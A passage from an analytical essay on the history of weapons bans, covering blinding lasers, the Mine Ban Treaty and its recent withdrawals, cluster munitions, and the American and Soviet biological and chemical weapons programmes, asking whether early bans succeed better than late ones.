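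Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. American forces in Iraq instead used dazzlers, which impair vision temporarily. This is a good record, but nobody inspects for compliance. A state that blinded soldiers through their binoculars could also claim to have obeyed the rules, because the protocol covers only unenhanced vision.

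*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum, went further and said that blinding lasers had never been produced. This seems inconsistent with the organization's earlier findings that Norinco had offered a finished product for sale and that the Defense Department had described a laser that "can blind" as operational in very limited quantities.

### The dispute over the precedent

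Human Rights Watch wrote the memorandum to persuade governments discussing autonomous weapons to ban them as they had banned blinding lasers. It argued that states had acted on lasers out of moral revulsion, fear that the weapons would spread, and a wish to clear up doubts about the law, and that all of these reasons applied to autonomous weapons. It added that the laser ban had not restricted useful lasers, so a new ban need not hold back civilian robots. Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, might transform warfare, but thought this made a ban more urgent.

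Crootof replied that it also makes a ban much less likely. She combined her list of features of successful bans with Watts's and found that only one of the twelve, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. States knew exactly what they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers, could do without them, and agreed on a narrow definition. Autonomous weapons were already in use, could do things no other weapon could, and had no agreed definition.

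Human Rights Watch mostly explains why a ban is needed, while Crootof asks whether states will accept one. Crootof has the better case on that question, though her list leaves out the fear of a weapon spreading to enemies. That fear seems to have influenced the Pentagon in 1995 and could influence powerful states again. But the Pentagon had little use for blinding lasers, and fear of spread is a much weaker motive for a government that expects to win wars with the weapon.

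Other critics doubt that the laser ban is worth copying at all. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* objects that the law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but allows one that burns him to death. Crootof calls the distinction "morally bizarre" but explains that states kept the lasers they thought they might need.

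## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans after wide use

Unlike blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions had been bought in bulk and used for decades before states banned them. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and more than fifty countries had made them. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Over thirty countries have produced cluster munitions, and the United States dropped more than 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973.

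### What wide use gave the campaigners

Landmines and cluster munitions keep killing people after a war ends. Mines explode when someone steps on them, and submunitions that failed to explode on landing can do the same. Common estimates in the mid-1990s were that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. The Red Cross surgeons who treated the wounded and the charities that cleared the mines became the core of the campaign for a ban. Survivors who had lost limbs could speak to delegates in person, whereas opponents of blinding lasers had no survivors to call on.

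Decades of fighting had also produced evidence about how useful mines were. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome and that armies rarely marked and watched their minefields as their manuals required. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in a newspaper advertisement that a ban would be militarily responsible.

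Something similar happened with cluster munitions. Britain wanted to keep the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device that supposedly failed only about 1% of the time. Israel fired it into southern Lebanon in 2006, and researchers who examined the ground afterwards put the failure rate nearer 10%. Britain gave up the M85 during the final negotiations in 2008. This evidence was available only because an army had used the weapon.

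### Leaving the consensus talks

Governments first took up mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The talks broke down in Vienna in 1995, at the same conference that banned blinding lasers, and resumed in Geneva in 1996. There the parties agreed to tighten the existing rules by requiring antipersonnel mines to be detectable and those scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct. States could delay some of these requirements for nine years, and they could keep making and using mines.

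Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back within fourteen months to sign a treaty. Only states that endorsed the goal of a ban could take a full part in the talks, while others could observe. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no single state could block the text.

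A conference in Oslo adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by ICBL-CMC, the international campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. The treaty came into force on 1 March 1999 and bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

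Norway repeated the method a decade later. In November 2006 the parties to the consensus treaty failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and Norway announced that it would host talks elsewhere. These opened in Oslo in February 2007, and in Dublin in May 2008 delegates from 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. (Campaigners have since proposed the same route for autonomous weapons.)

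The United States and other large owners returned to the consensus forum and proposed a weaker agreement that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 about fifty states, most of them members of the new convention, rejected it because they thought it would give legal cover to newer cluster munitions. Their objection was enough to defeat the proposal under the same consensus rule that had earlier let the owners block a ban.

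### The American refusal of 1997

The United States at first supported eliminating antipersonnel mines, and in 1994 President Clinton asked the UN General Assembly to work towards that goal. But American forces relied on these mines in their plans for Korea, to slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, which is only about 50 kilometres from the border. They also relied on them in "mixed" systems, which scatter antitank mines together with antipersonnel mines that keep enemy soldiers from clearing the antitank mines by hand.

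The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, insisted on keeping both until they had replacements. In July 1997 they and the regional commanders wrote to Congress to oppose a bill that would have stopped new deployments of antipersonnel mines, arguing that the bill would put American troops at risk. General James Hollingsworth, one of the fifteen who had written to Clinton, disagreed. He had commanded the forces guarding the approaches to Seoul and thought that mines would get in the way of an American counterattack.

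American negotiators joined the Ottawa talks only for the last round, and asked for an exception for Korea and a definition that left out mixed systems, which combine antipersonnel and antitank mines. In the final days they narrowed their demands to two. They wanted nine years to phase out the mines their forces already relied on, and they wanted the antipersonnel mines in mixed systems to count as the kind of protective device for antitank mines that the draft already allowed. The other delegations refused. On 17 September, the day before the conference adopted the treaty, Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. He told the Pentagon to find alternatives so that American forces could stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006. In 2004, George W. Bush's administration dropped the plan to join.

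This is fairly good evidence of entrenchment. Clinton's negotiators asked for time, whereas a government that thinks a weapon irreplaceable refuses to discuss a ban. Their request suggests that much of the difficulty lay in replacing equipment and rewriting plans. If a ban had been adopted before the mixed systems entered service in the 1970s and 1980s, the negotiators would not have needed to make their second demand. They would still have had reason to make the first, because the danger to Seoul predated this equipment.

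The voting rules mattered as much as the timing. If the Ottawa negotiations had required consensus, the United States would probably have got its exceptions, or there would have been no treaty. The negotiators chose a treaty without those exceptions, and the United States, the country with the most influence over other armies, did not join. Russia and China also stayed out, and all three countries later stayed out of the cluster munitions convention.

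### What else late timing cost

Both treaties leave out weapons that participating states wanted to keep. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover mines meant for vehicles, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. It also does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

The cluster munitions convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic systems that destroy or disable it if it misses. Germany, France and Sweden had developed artillery shells that fit this description. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because such shells should leave few live explosives behind, and those were the main complaint about cluster munitions. Another clause lets members fight alongside allies who still use cluster munitions. American allies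 insisted on it because the United States had a large stock and no intention of giving it up.

Narrow drafting isn't peculiar to late bans, though, since the blinding laser protocol has exemptions of the same kind.

Because these weapons were banned only after wide use, contaminated land still has to be cleared. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that at least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination from antipersonnel mines. When ICBL-CMC published its 2025 survey, 32 treaty members still had deadlines to clear their land, and 26 of those had been working at it for twenty years or more. Governments spent $1.07 billion on clearance, help for victims and related work in 2024, but this funding is unreliable. The United States froze foreign aid in February 2025, which according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure*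 (2026) disrupted the clearance of submunitions in Southeast Asia, and later cuts reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

The treaties still removed many weapons. ICBL-CMC counts 94 states that have finished destroying their mines, more than 55 million in all. Greece and Ukraine are the two members that still have stocks to destroy, long past their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Members of the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their declared stocks in December 2023, about 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions. Early bans have not led to destruction on this scale because there were few weapons to destroy.

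### Who joined and who refused

The mine treaty reached 166 members in 2025, leaving 31 states outside, before some members withdrew in the following months. If past investment decides who joins a ban, states that made mines should have stayed out much more often than other states.

Countries that had made antipersonnel mines stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty more often than other countries, but most of them joined. Amnesty International USA reported that 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made these mines had stopped. Of those 41, only Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stayed outside the treaty. ICBL-CMC lists another 12 states, all non-members, that still make mines or have not ruled out making them. These figures allow a rough comparison with membership by alliance or region.

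| Group | Members of the mine treaty in 2025, before the withdrawals |
|---|---|
| States that have made antipersonnel mines | About 37 of 53 (70%) |
| All other states | About 129 of 144 (90%) |
| European Union | 27 of 27 |
| NATO | 31 of 32 |
| African Union | 51 of 55 |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations | 6 of 10 |

Mine producers were three times as likely as other states to stay out of the ban, yet Italy, one of the world's largest exporters, joined and destroyed about seven million mines. Membership in NATO or the European Union seems to predict joining far better, though other factors may explain this pattern. Most members of both were rich, at peace and under no threat of invasion in the late 1990s, and some later entrants had strong reasons to please the older members.

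NATO's split over cluster munitions helps to separate these influences. Eight of its 32 current members never joined the convention: Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Poland, Romania, Turkey and the United States. All but the United States are either near Russia or, like Greece and Turkey, have a tense relationship with a neighbour. Investment could also explain why Greece, Poland, Romania and Turkey refused, since they had made cluster munitions, but not why Estonia and Latvia did, since neither is known to have had any. Germany joined and destroyed about 63 million submunitions, and Britain joined and destroyed nearly 39 million.

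Many of the states that refused the mine treaty also face an enemy across a border, including India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Israel and Syria. Greece and Turkey joined the treaty on the same day in 2003, so neither had to fear being the only side to give up the weapon.

A threatened border therefore predicts refusal to join the bans better than past investment does, though both have some effect. This supports the utility explanation more than the timing explanation, because mines and cluster munitions are most useful to a country that expects an invasion. Germany could scrap tens of millions of submunitions because it no longer expected a Soviet tank attack.

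### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025), leaving 111 members. Vanuatu joined that September, bringing the total back to 112 (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty*, 2025). Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, thought Lithuania's decision had already affected the mine treaty, and warned in a Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor press release (2025) of a "wider domino effect".

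On 18 March, less than two weeks after Lithuania's exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed freedom of choice. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic states ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon has since joined, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts membership at 162.

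The governments that left the treaty are now buying antipersonnel mines, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland have all said they would start making them. Counter-IED Report, a trade publication, reports that the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the country's borders within 48 hours of a threat. Finland plans to acquire one million mines, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, Overton (2026) criticises the plan for the danger to civilians.

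Ukraine cannot leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when the treaty's six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The United States had supplied it with antipersonnel mines after November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* reports that officials in Washington wanted to counter Russia's growing reliance on infantry attacks. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. According to ABC News, the 2026 edition of the Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines too.

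### Are late bans weak, or does any ban yield to a grave threat?

Entrenchment doesn't explain these exits well, because the governments left in order to acquire a weapon. Finland had no stockpile or production line left to protect, and Lithuania had reported no cluster munitions when it joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Nor had their armed forces been asking for it. ICBL-CMC collected what the commanders had said before the politicians decided:

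- In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said that antipersonnel mines were not a critical or necessary capability.
- In January 2024 the Latvian commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that the army had far more efficient weapons, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields would tie up many soldiers.
- In December 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself.

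The fighting in Ukraine may have changed some minds, since Kalniņš's point about mechanised troops applies less to soldiers who attack on foot. But Merilo spoke only three months before the ministers' announcement. Politicians seem to have wanted to keep every option open and to show voters and Russia that they were serious, however useful the mines were. Neither a lobby for old equipment nor a simple judgment of military usefulness fully explains that.

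The exit clause also encouraged them to leave early. A government that thinks it may need mines in a war has to withdraw while it is at peace, or it ends up in Ukraine's position. When Finland's prime minister announced the withdrawal, he said the country faced no immediate military threat.

Banning mines after wide use may have made the ban easier to leave. Mines are cheap and simple, and every army knows how to use them, so a state that leaves can have a working stock fairly soon. A state that left the ban on blinding lasers would first have to develop the weapon and work out how to use it.

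Early bans have not shown that they would do better under the same pressure. The 1899 ban on gas shells failed within months of the start of the First World War, and the blinding laser protocol has never faced a crisis in which its members badly wanted the weapon. The evidence suggests that a grave threat can break either kind of ban, though it doesn't always. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, but its border is short, remote and in the far north. The other five European NATO members that border Russia have all left the mine treaty, so it failed to hold most of the members that faced a crisis. The other 161 states that were members in 2025 remain, but many of them have had no strong reason to leave.

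### What changed outside the treaties

The United States never joined the mine treaty, but its practice moved close to the treaty's terms. Amnesty International USA noted that American forces had used no antipersonnel mines since 1991, except for a single munition in 2002, and that the country had exported none since 1992 and made none since 1997. The restraint on use and exports began before the treaty, so the treaty can't have started it, though the stigma the treaty created may have prolonged it.

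The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes how presidents then changed the policy repeatedly. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration gave up producing antipersonnel mines and using them anywhere except Korea. In January 2020 Donald Trump's administration allowed both again. The Department of Defense argued at the time that withholding mines would risk American lives, and that modern ones destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Joe Biden's administration restored the Korea-only rule in 2022, when an official put the stockpile at about three million, according to South China Morning Post's *US bans use of anti-personnel landmines everywhere*. In 2024 the Biden administration broke its own rule against transfers by sending mines to Ukraine.

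Trump's second administration lifted the limits again in December 2025. A memo from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, described an expected policy of destroying only mines that no longer work or are unsafe, and continuing to develop weapons that deny ground to an enemy. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from a Quaker lobbying group, says the new policy allows use, transfer and production. The United States still has the mines nearly three decades after Clinton asked for nine years to find replacements.

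The ban on cluster munitions did affect production in countries that had not joined it, but the effect may not last. The last American manufacturer stopped in 2016, and Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker had stopped too. But in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and transfer them to the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). The findings report no new American production so far, but signs that the country plans it. They also report that Russia used North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) adds that monitors could not verify allegations that Israel used them in Lebanon and that Israel or the United States used them in Iran.

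Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The longer record for mines is better. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell to roughly 3,500 in 2013, far below the estimates of the mid-1990s, although those estimates were rough and not strictly comparable with the later figures. The number had roughly doubled by 2025, when half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. In 2024 the largest group of victims, 2,077 people, had set off improvised mines. Armed groups, which can't sign treaties between states, make many of these mines.

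## Giving up established biological and chemical weapons programmes

The landmine treaty lost most of the members that felt threatened by Russia. Biological and chemical weapons are a different test of whether early bans are easier, because the countries that had invested most in these weapons agreed to give them up. Both superpowers had laboratories, factories, budgets and trained units for them. Their agreement suggests that investment alone is not enough to block a ban.

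The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed a ban on them in 1972 and then broke it on an enormous scale. Chemical weapons took much longer to give up. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States in 2023.

### The American biological arsenal

The United States started its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, largely because it feared a German one. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, reports that the main research centre, Camp Detrick in Maryland, had about 3,900 staff by 1943, nearly all of them military. The Army opened a production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, in 1951, and within a few years the plant was making the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia.

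By the late 1960s the US Army had loaded five kinds of microbe and two toxins into bomblets and spray tanks and stored them in refrigerated bunkers. Jonathan Tucker, a historian of chemical and biological weapons, writes in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that President Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had come to fruition.

By 1969 the United States had factories and stocks for biological warfare, but it had barely fielded the weapon. The best description of the programme is *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret review by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group. It lists only eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles that could deliver germs. The programme cost $34.9 million a year, roughly 0.04% of the defence budget, and the Pentagon had been cutting the programme's research funding since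 1964.

### Who wanted to keep it

By 1969 the programme had also become embarrassing. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah the year before, probably from nerve gas. Then the Army planned to send about 809 railway carloads of obsolete gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* describes how critics in Congress stopped the shipment after a public outcry. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, whose department owned the weapons, expected more criticism and asked for a review in April 1969.

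The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the main defenders of an offensive programme. As the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group set out the case, keeping one might deter an enemy from using germs first. The existing plant could start production in 30 days, whereas rebuilding from nothing would take two or three years. Germs that made people ill without killing them might also help before an amphibious landing, perhaps more humanely than bombs.

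The arguments against biological weapons were mostly about their usefulness. Germs take time to make people ill, so they are little help to soldiers who need a quick result. They may also spread beyond the target. An enemy might mistake an incapacitating germ for a lethal one and respond accordingly. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

Outside scientists made the same points. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers, describes how the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, told Kissinger that a scientific panel had already recommended destroying the stocks.

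Meselson and others also worried that the weapons would spread. The interdepartmental group noted that even a country with little modern industry could make crude biological weapons using openly available information. A cheap way to kill large numbers of people may help weaker countries far more than a superpower that already has nuclear weapons. The Pentagon wanted to ban blinding lasers in 1995 for a similar reason.

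Laird favoured defensive research only, and State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. Summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* record that the Defense Department was late with its contribution and Kissinger had to extend the deadline. The review still took less than six months. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970.

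Nixon also had political motives. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved this.

### What Nixon kept

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ended official use of the term "chemical and biological warfare" and required officials to treat the two separately. This let Nixon give up biological weapons completely while keeping much of the chemical arsenal.

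| Weapon | Position in 1969 | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Eight aircraft spray devices; never used by US forces | Gave up all use and destroyed the stock |
| Lethal gas | About 30,000 tons; no new purchases | Kept it, for retaliation only |
| Incapacitating chemicals | 49 tons of an unreliable agent | Promised not to use them first |
| Tear gas and herbicides | In use in Vietnam; $67 million of purchases planned for fiscal 1970 | Went on using them |

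American forces gave up biological weapons, which they had never used, but kept weapons they were using every week, including tear gas. Commanders in Vietnam valued tear gas for driving enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels, and the military bought 4 million pounds of it in fiscal 1969. This fits the claim that weapons are easier to ban before militaries invest in them. It fits equally well with the explanation that militaries keep weapons they find useful, since the military bought tear gas in bulk because it worked.

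In April 1975, in the last weeks of the Vietnam War, President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with some exceptions. The military still had the equipment and experience to use them, but it was no longer fighting the war that had made them valuable. This suggests that their usefulness had been a bigger obstacle to giving them up than past investment in them.

Neither explanation fits lethal gas well. The Army was not buying any, and the interdepartmental group called American stocks of modern gas munitions "grossly inadequate" for large-scale operations. Nixon kept the stocks mainly because the Soviet Union also had gas.

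The biological programme's staff and buildings were surprisingly easy to move to civilian work. The government turned laboratories at Detrick over to cancer research, and the Pine Bluff plant became a centre for toxicology. Microbiologists can move to civilian research much more easily than a factory can switch from making artillery shells. But Wampler recounts that the Central Intelligence Agency kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. A Senate committee exposed the store in 1975.

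### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. Its draft did not include routine inspections, but it would have let the United Nations investigate complaints. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, and proposed that each state police its own compliance. It accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971.

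States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans developing, making and holding biological weapons and requires members to destroy or convert any they have. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided to disarm whether or not anyone else did. A government that thinks its own weapon is nearly worthless can sign even if it doubts that its rival will comply. This low opinion of the weapon therefore made the treaty easy to reach, but it also allowed weak terms that made cheating easy.

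### Why the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the programme was stagnating by the late 1960s. A scientist in the programme recalled that the military command considered closing it. Most senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology had not recovered from decades in which the state suppressed genetics.

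The United States and the Soviet Union both started with modest programmes that most of their generals didn't value. The United States closed its programme, while the Soviet Union decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger one.

Zilinskas attributes the Soviet decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist with access to the leadership, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West and argued that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the party would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme for much of the time since 1939.

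Smirnov's career is a good example of entrenchment, but Ovchinnikov wanted money for laboratories that did not exist yet. Zilinskas describes the programme's staff in the 1960s as a modest group with little say over policy, so existing investment had not given it much influence. The promise of future investment seems to have mattered more. Secrecy also helped. In Washington a critic like Meselson could send papers to the president's adviser, but in Moscow almost everyone who knew about the programme worked in it or supervised it. Collingridge expected experts' optimism to go unchecked in such conditions.

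Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the Soviet programme that American work was continuing. The US government had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a history that Zilinskas wrote with Milton Leitenberg. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had disarmed, so honest suspicion is at best a partial explanation for the Soviet programme. The Soviet files remain closed, and the motive is still uncertain.

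The result was the largest biological weapons programme any country has had. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposed drug company called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated the programme's workforce at about 60,000. In 1979 a plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

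Scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the programme's full extent. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that it existed, and still keep outsiders out of the military laboratories.

The Soviet case is evidence both for and against the claim that weapons are easier to ban before militaries and industries invest in them. A large programme continued for nearly twenty years under a ban, and ended only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But most of that programme was built after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, because the treaty gave other states no way to look for it.

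### Gas: a ban on use, then on possession

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it did not require armies to give up any of the gas they held. Eighty-four states had joined by 1969 (the United States ratified only in 1975), and 39 of them had attached reservations or declarations. Under many of these, the ban would no longer bind the state towards an enemy that broke it. In practice the protocol was a promise not to use gas first, and armies could keep stockpiling it.

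The promise not to use gas held best between enemies who could both use it. The main powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, each time against an opponent with little ability to retaliate with gas. This supports Scharre and Lamberth's view that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does.

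It also gave governments a reason to keep stocks. In 1969, American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet stockpile at 175,000 to 275,000 tons, although a minority of them thought the evidence was too weak to support any estimate. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes. The Soviet Union may have got rid of some gas in between, but the American estimate was probably much too high.

The United States and the Soviet Union each kept chemical weapons partly because the other had them. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist whom Zilinskas quotes, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons had become a secondary means of fighting, but that the Soviet Union could not let the United States be superior in them. Danilevich may have been playing down their role. The interdepartmental group had good indications that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war called for chemical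 warheads on about a third of the army's tactical missiles and rockets.

Support for chemical weapons within the US Army was weak. In 1973 the Army announced plans to abolish its Chemical Corps, the branch that specialised in gas. It changed its mind after that year's Arab–Israeli war, when captured Soviet vehicles turned out to have elaborate protection against chemical attack.

The United States stopped making lethal gas in 1969, and Congress refused for years to pay for more. In 1985 it agreed to a new "binary" shell, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix in flight to form nerve gas. The same law ordered the Army to destroy the old stock. Production of the new shells began in December 1987.

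Supporters of the binary shell argued that it would give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, the same argument the interdepartmental group had made in 1969 for keeping the old stocks. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in April 1987, before the first binary shell left the factory, that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. In June 1990, he and George H. W. Bush agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, which seemed to support the argument for the shell. The planned American production may have influenced Gorbachev, but so may the cost of the arms race and his wish for better relations with the West, which led to several other arms agreements in the same years.

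The 1990 agreement never came into force, because a broader treaty superseded it. Iraq's gas attacks had shown that chemical weapons were spreading to smaller states, and the 1991 Gulf War had shown how little American forces needed them. In May 1991 Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve and promised that, once a global ban was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation for a chemical attack.

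States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can also visit civilian chemical plants. More than 190 states have joined the convention.

### The cost of destroying the stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states ten years from 1997 to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes, most of it held by Russia and the United States, which both missed the 2012 deadline.

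In 1985 the US Army estimated that it could destroy the country's chemical weapons by 1994 for about $1.7 billion. It finished in July 2023 after spending roughly $40 billion, or about $1.3 million for each ton of gas. People who lived near the depots opposed incinerators, and Congress would not let the Army move the weapons between states, so the Army had to build separate plants at nine sites. It had destroyed its biological weapons far more easily, between 1970 and 1972, because heat and disinfectant kill most microbes.

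The treaty caused little of this expense. The shells were ageing and some were leaking, and Congress had ordered their destruction eight years before the treaty existed, so the United States would have had to pay most of the bill even if it had rejected the ban. The cost of dismantling is therefore a weaker obstacle to a late ban than it first appears, though a government that has not yet admitted that its stocks are worthless may still treat the cost as a reason to refuse.

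Destroying the declared stocks has not ended the use of chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force later attacked towns with sarin and chlorine. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last declared weapons, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of Soviet design. Britain blamed the Russian state. The quantities in these cases were small compared with the tens of thousands of tonnes that armies once held ready for a European war.

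### Did investment matter?

The American biological programme is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the timing claim, that a weapon with factories and trained staff is nearly impossible to ban. Nixon closed it within months, and the only important group that wanted to keep it gave way. But the programme was small, and the generals who might have fought for it had nuclear weapons instead. Nixon's decision shows that investment alone doesn't protect a weapon, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if the weapon had mattered to the armed services.

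Nixon's ban also outlasted the view that had led to it, that biological weapons had little military value. By 1986 Pentagon officials had changed their minds, and one of them, Douglas Feith, told Congress that biological weapons could no longer be regarded as militarily insignificant. The Reagan administration spent more on defensive research but did not leave the convention or rebuild the arsenal. By then the United States had no production plant and no offensive programme office to argue for one, and restarting would have meant breaking or leaving a treaty. The Soviet Union did not close its programme, and the people who defended it stayed. Closing a programme can remove those people, in which case a late ban gains some of the advantages of an early one.

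States had invested more in chemical weapons than in biological ones, and took far longer to ban them. The American chemical programme cost about five times as much as the biological one in 1969, and states needed another 24 years to agree on a treaty. The delay came partly from the difficulty of inspecting chemical and drug companies and partly from the arsenals themselves, since neither superpower would disarm while the other kept its gas. The end of the Cold War removed the fear of disarming alone but did not shrink the factories or stockpiles. Both governments then gave up weapons they had kept for decades.

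In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco argues that attempts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power. Chemical and biological weapons never became central for either superpower, so these cases don't test her argument. They do narrow the claim about timing, because when a government had a substitute and did not fear a rival's stockpile, past investment made a ban slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. If early action is ever essential, it is more likely to be for weapons that armed forces would find hard to do without.

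## Civilian industry: the chemical and biotechnology companies

Governments ran the biological and chemical weapons programmes that the superpowers gave up, but a ban with inspections also has to cover private companies. In 1991 American chemical manufacturers employed 846,400 people, and the country's roughly 20,000 chemical plants had about a third of the world's production capacity. Many of the industry's products can be made into weapons with little processing. For example, thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, can be converted into mustard gas in a single step.

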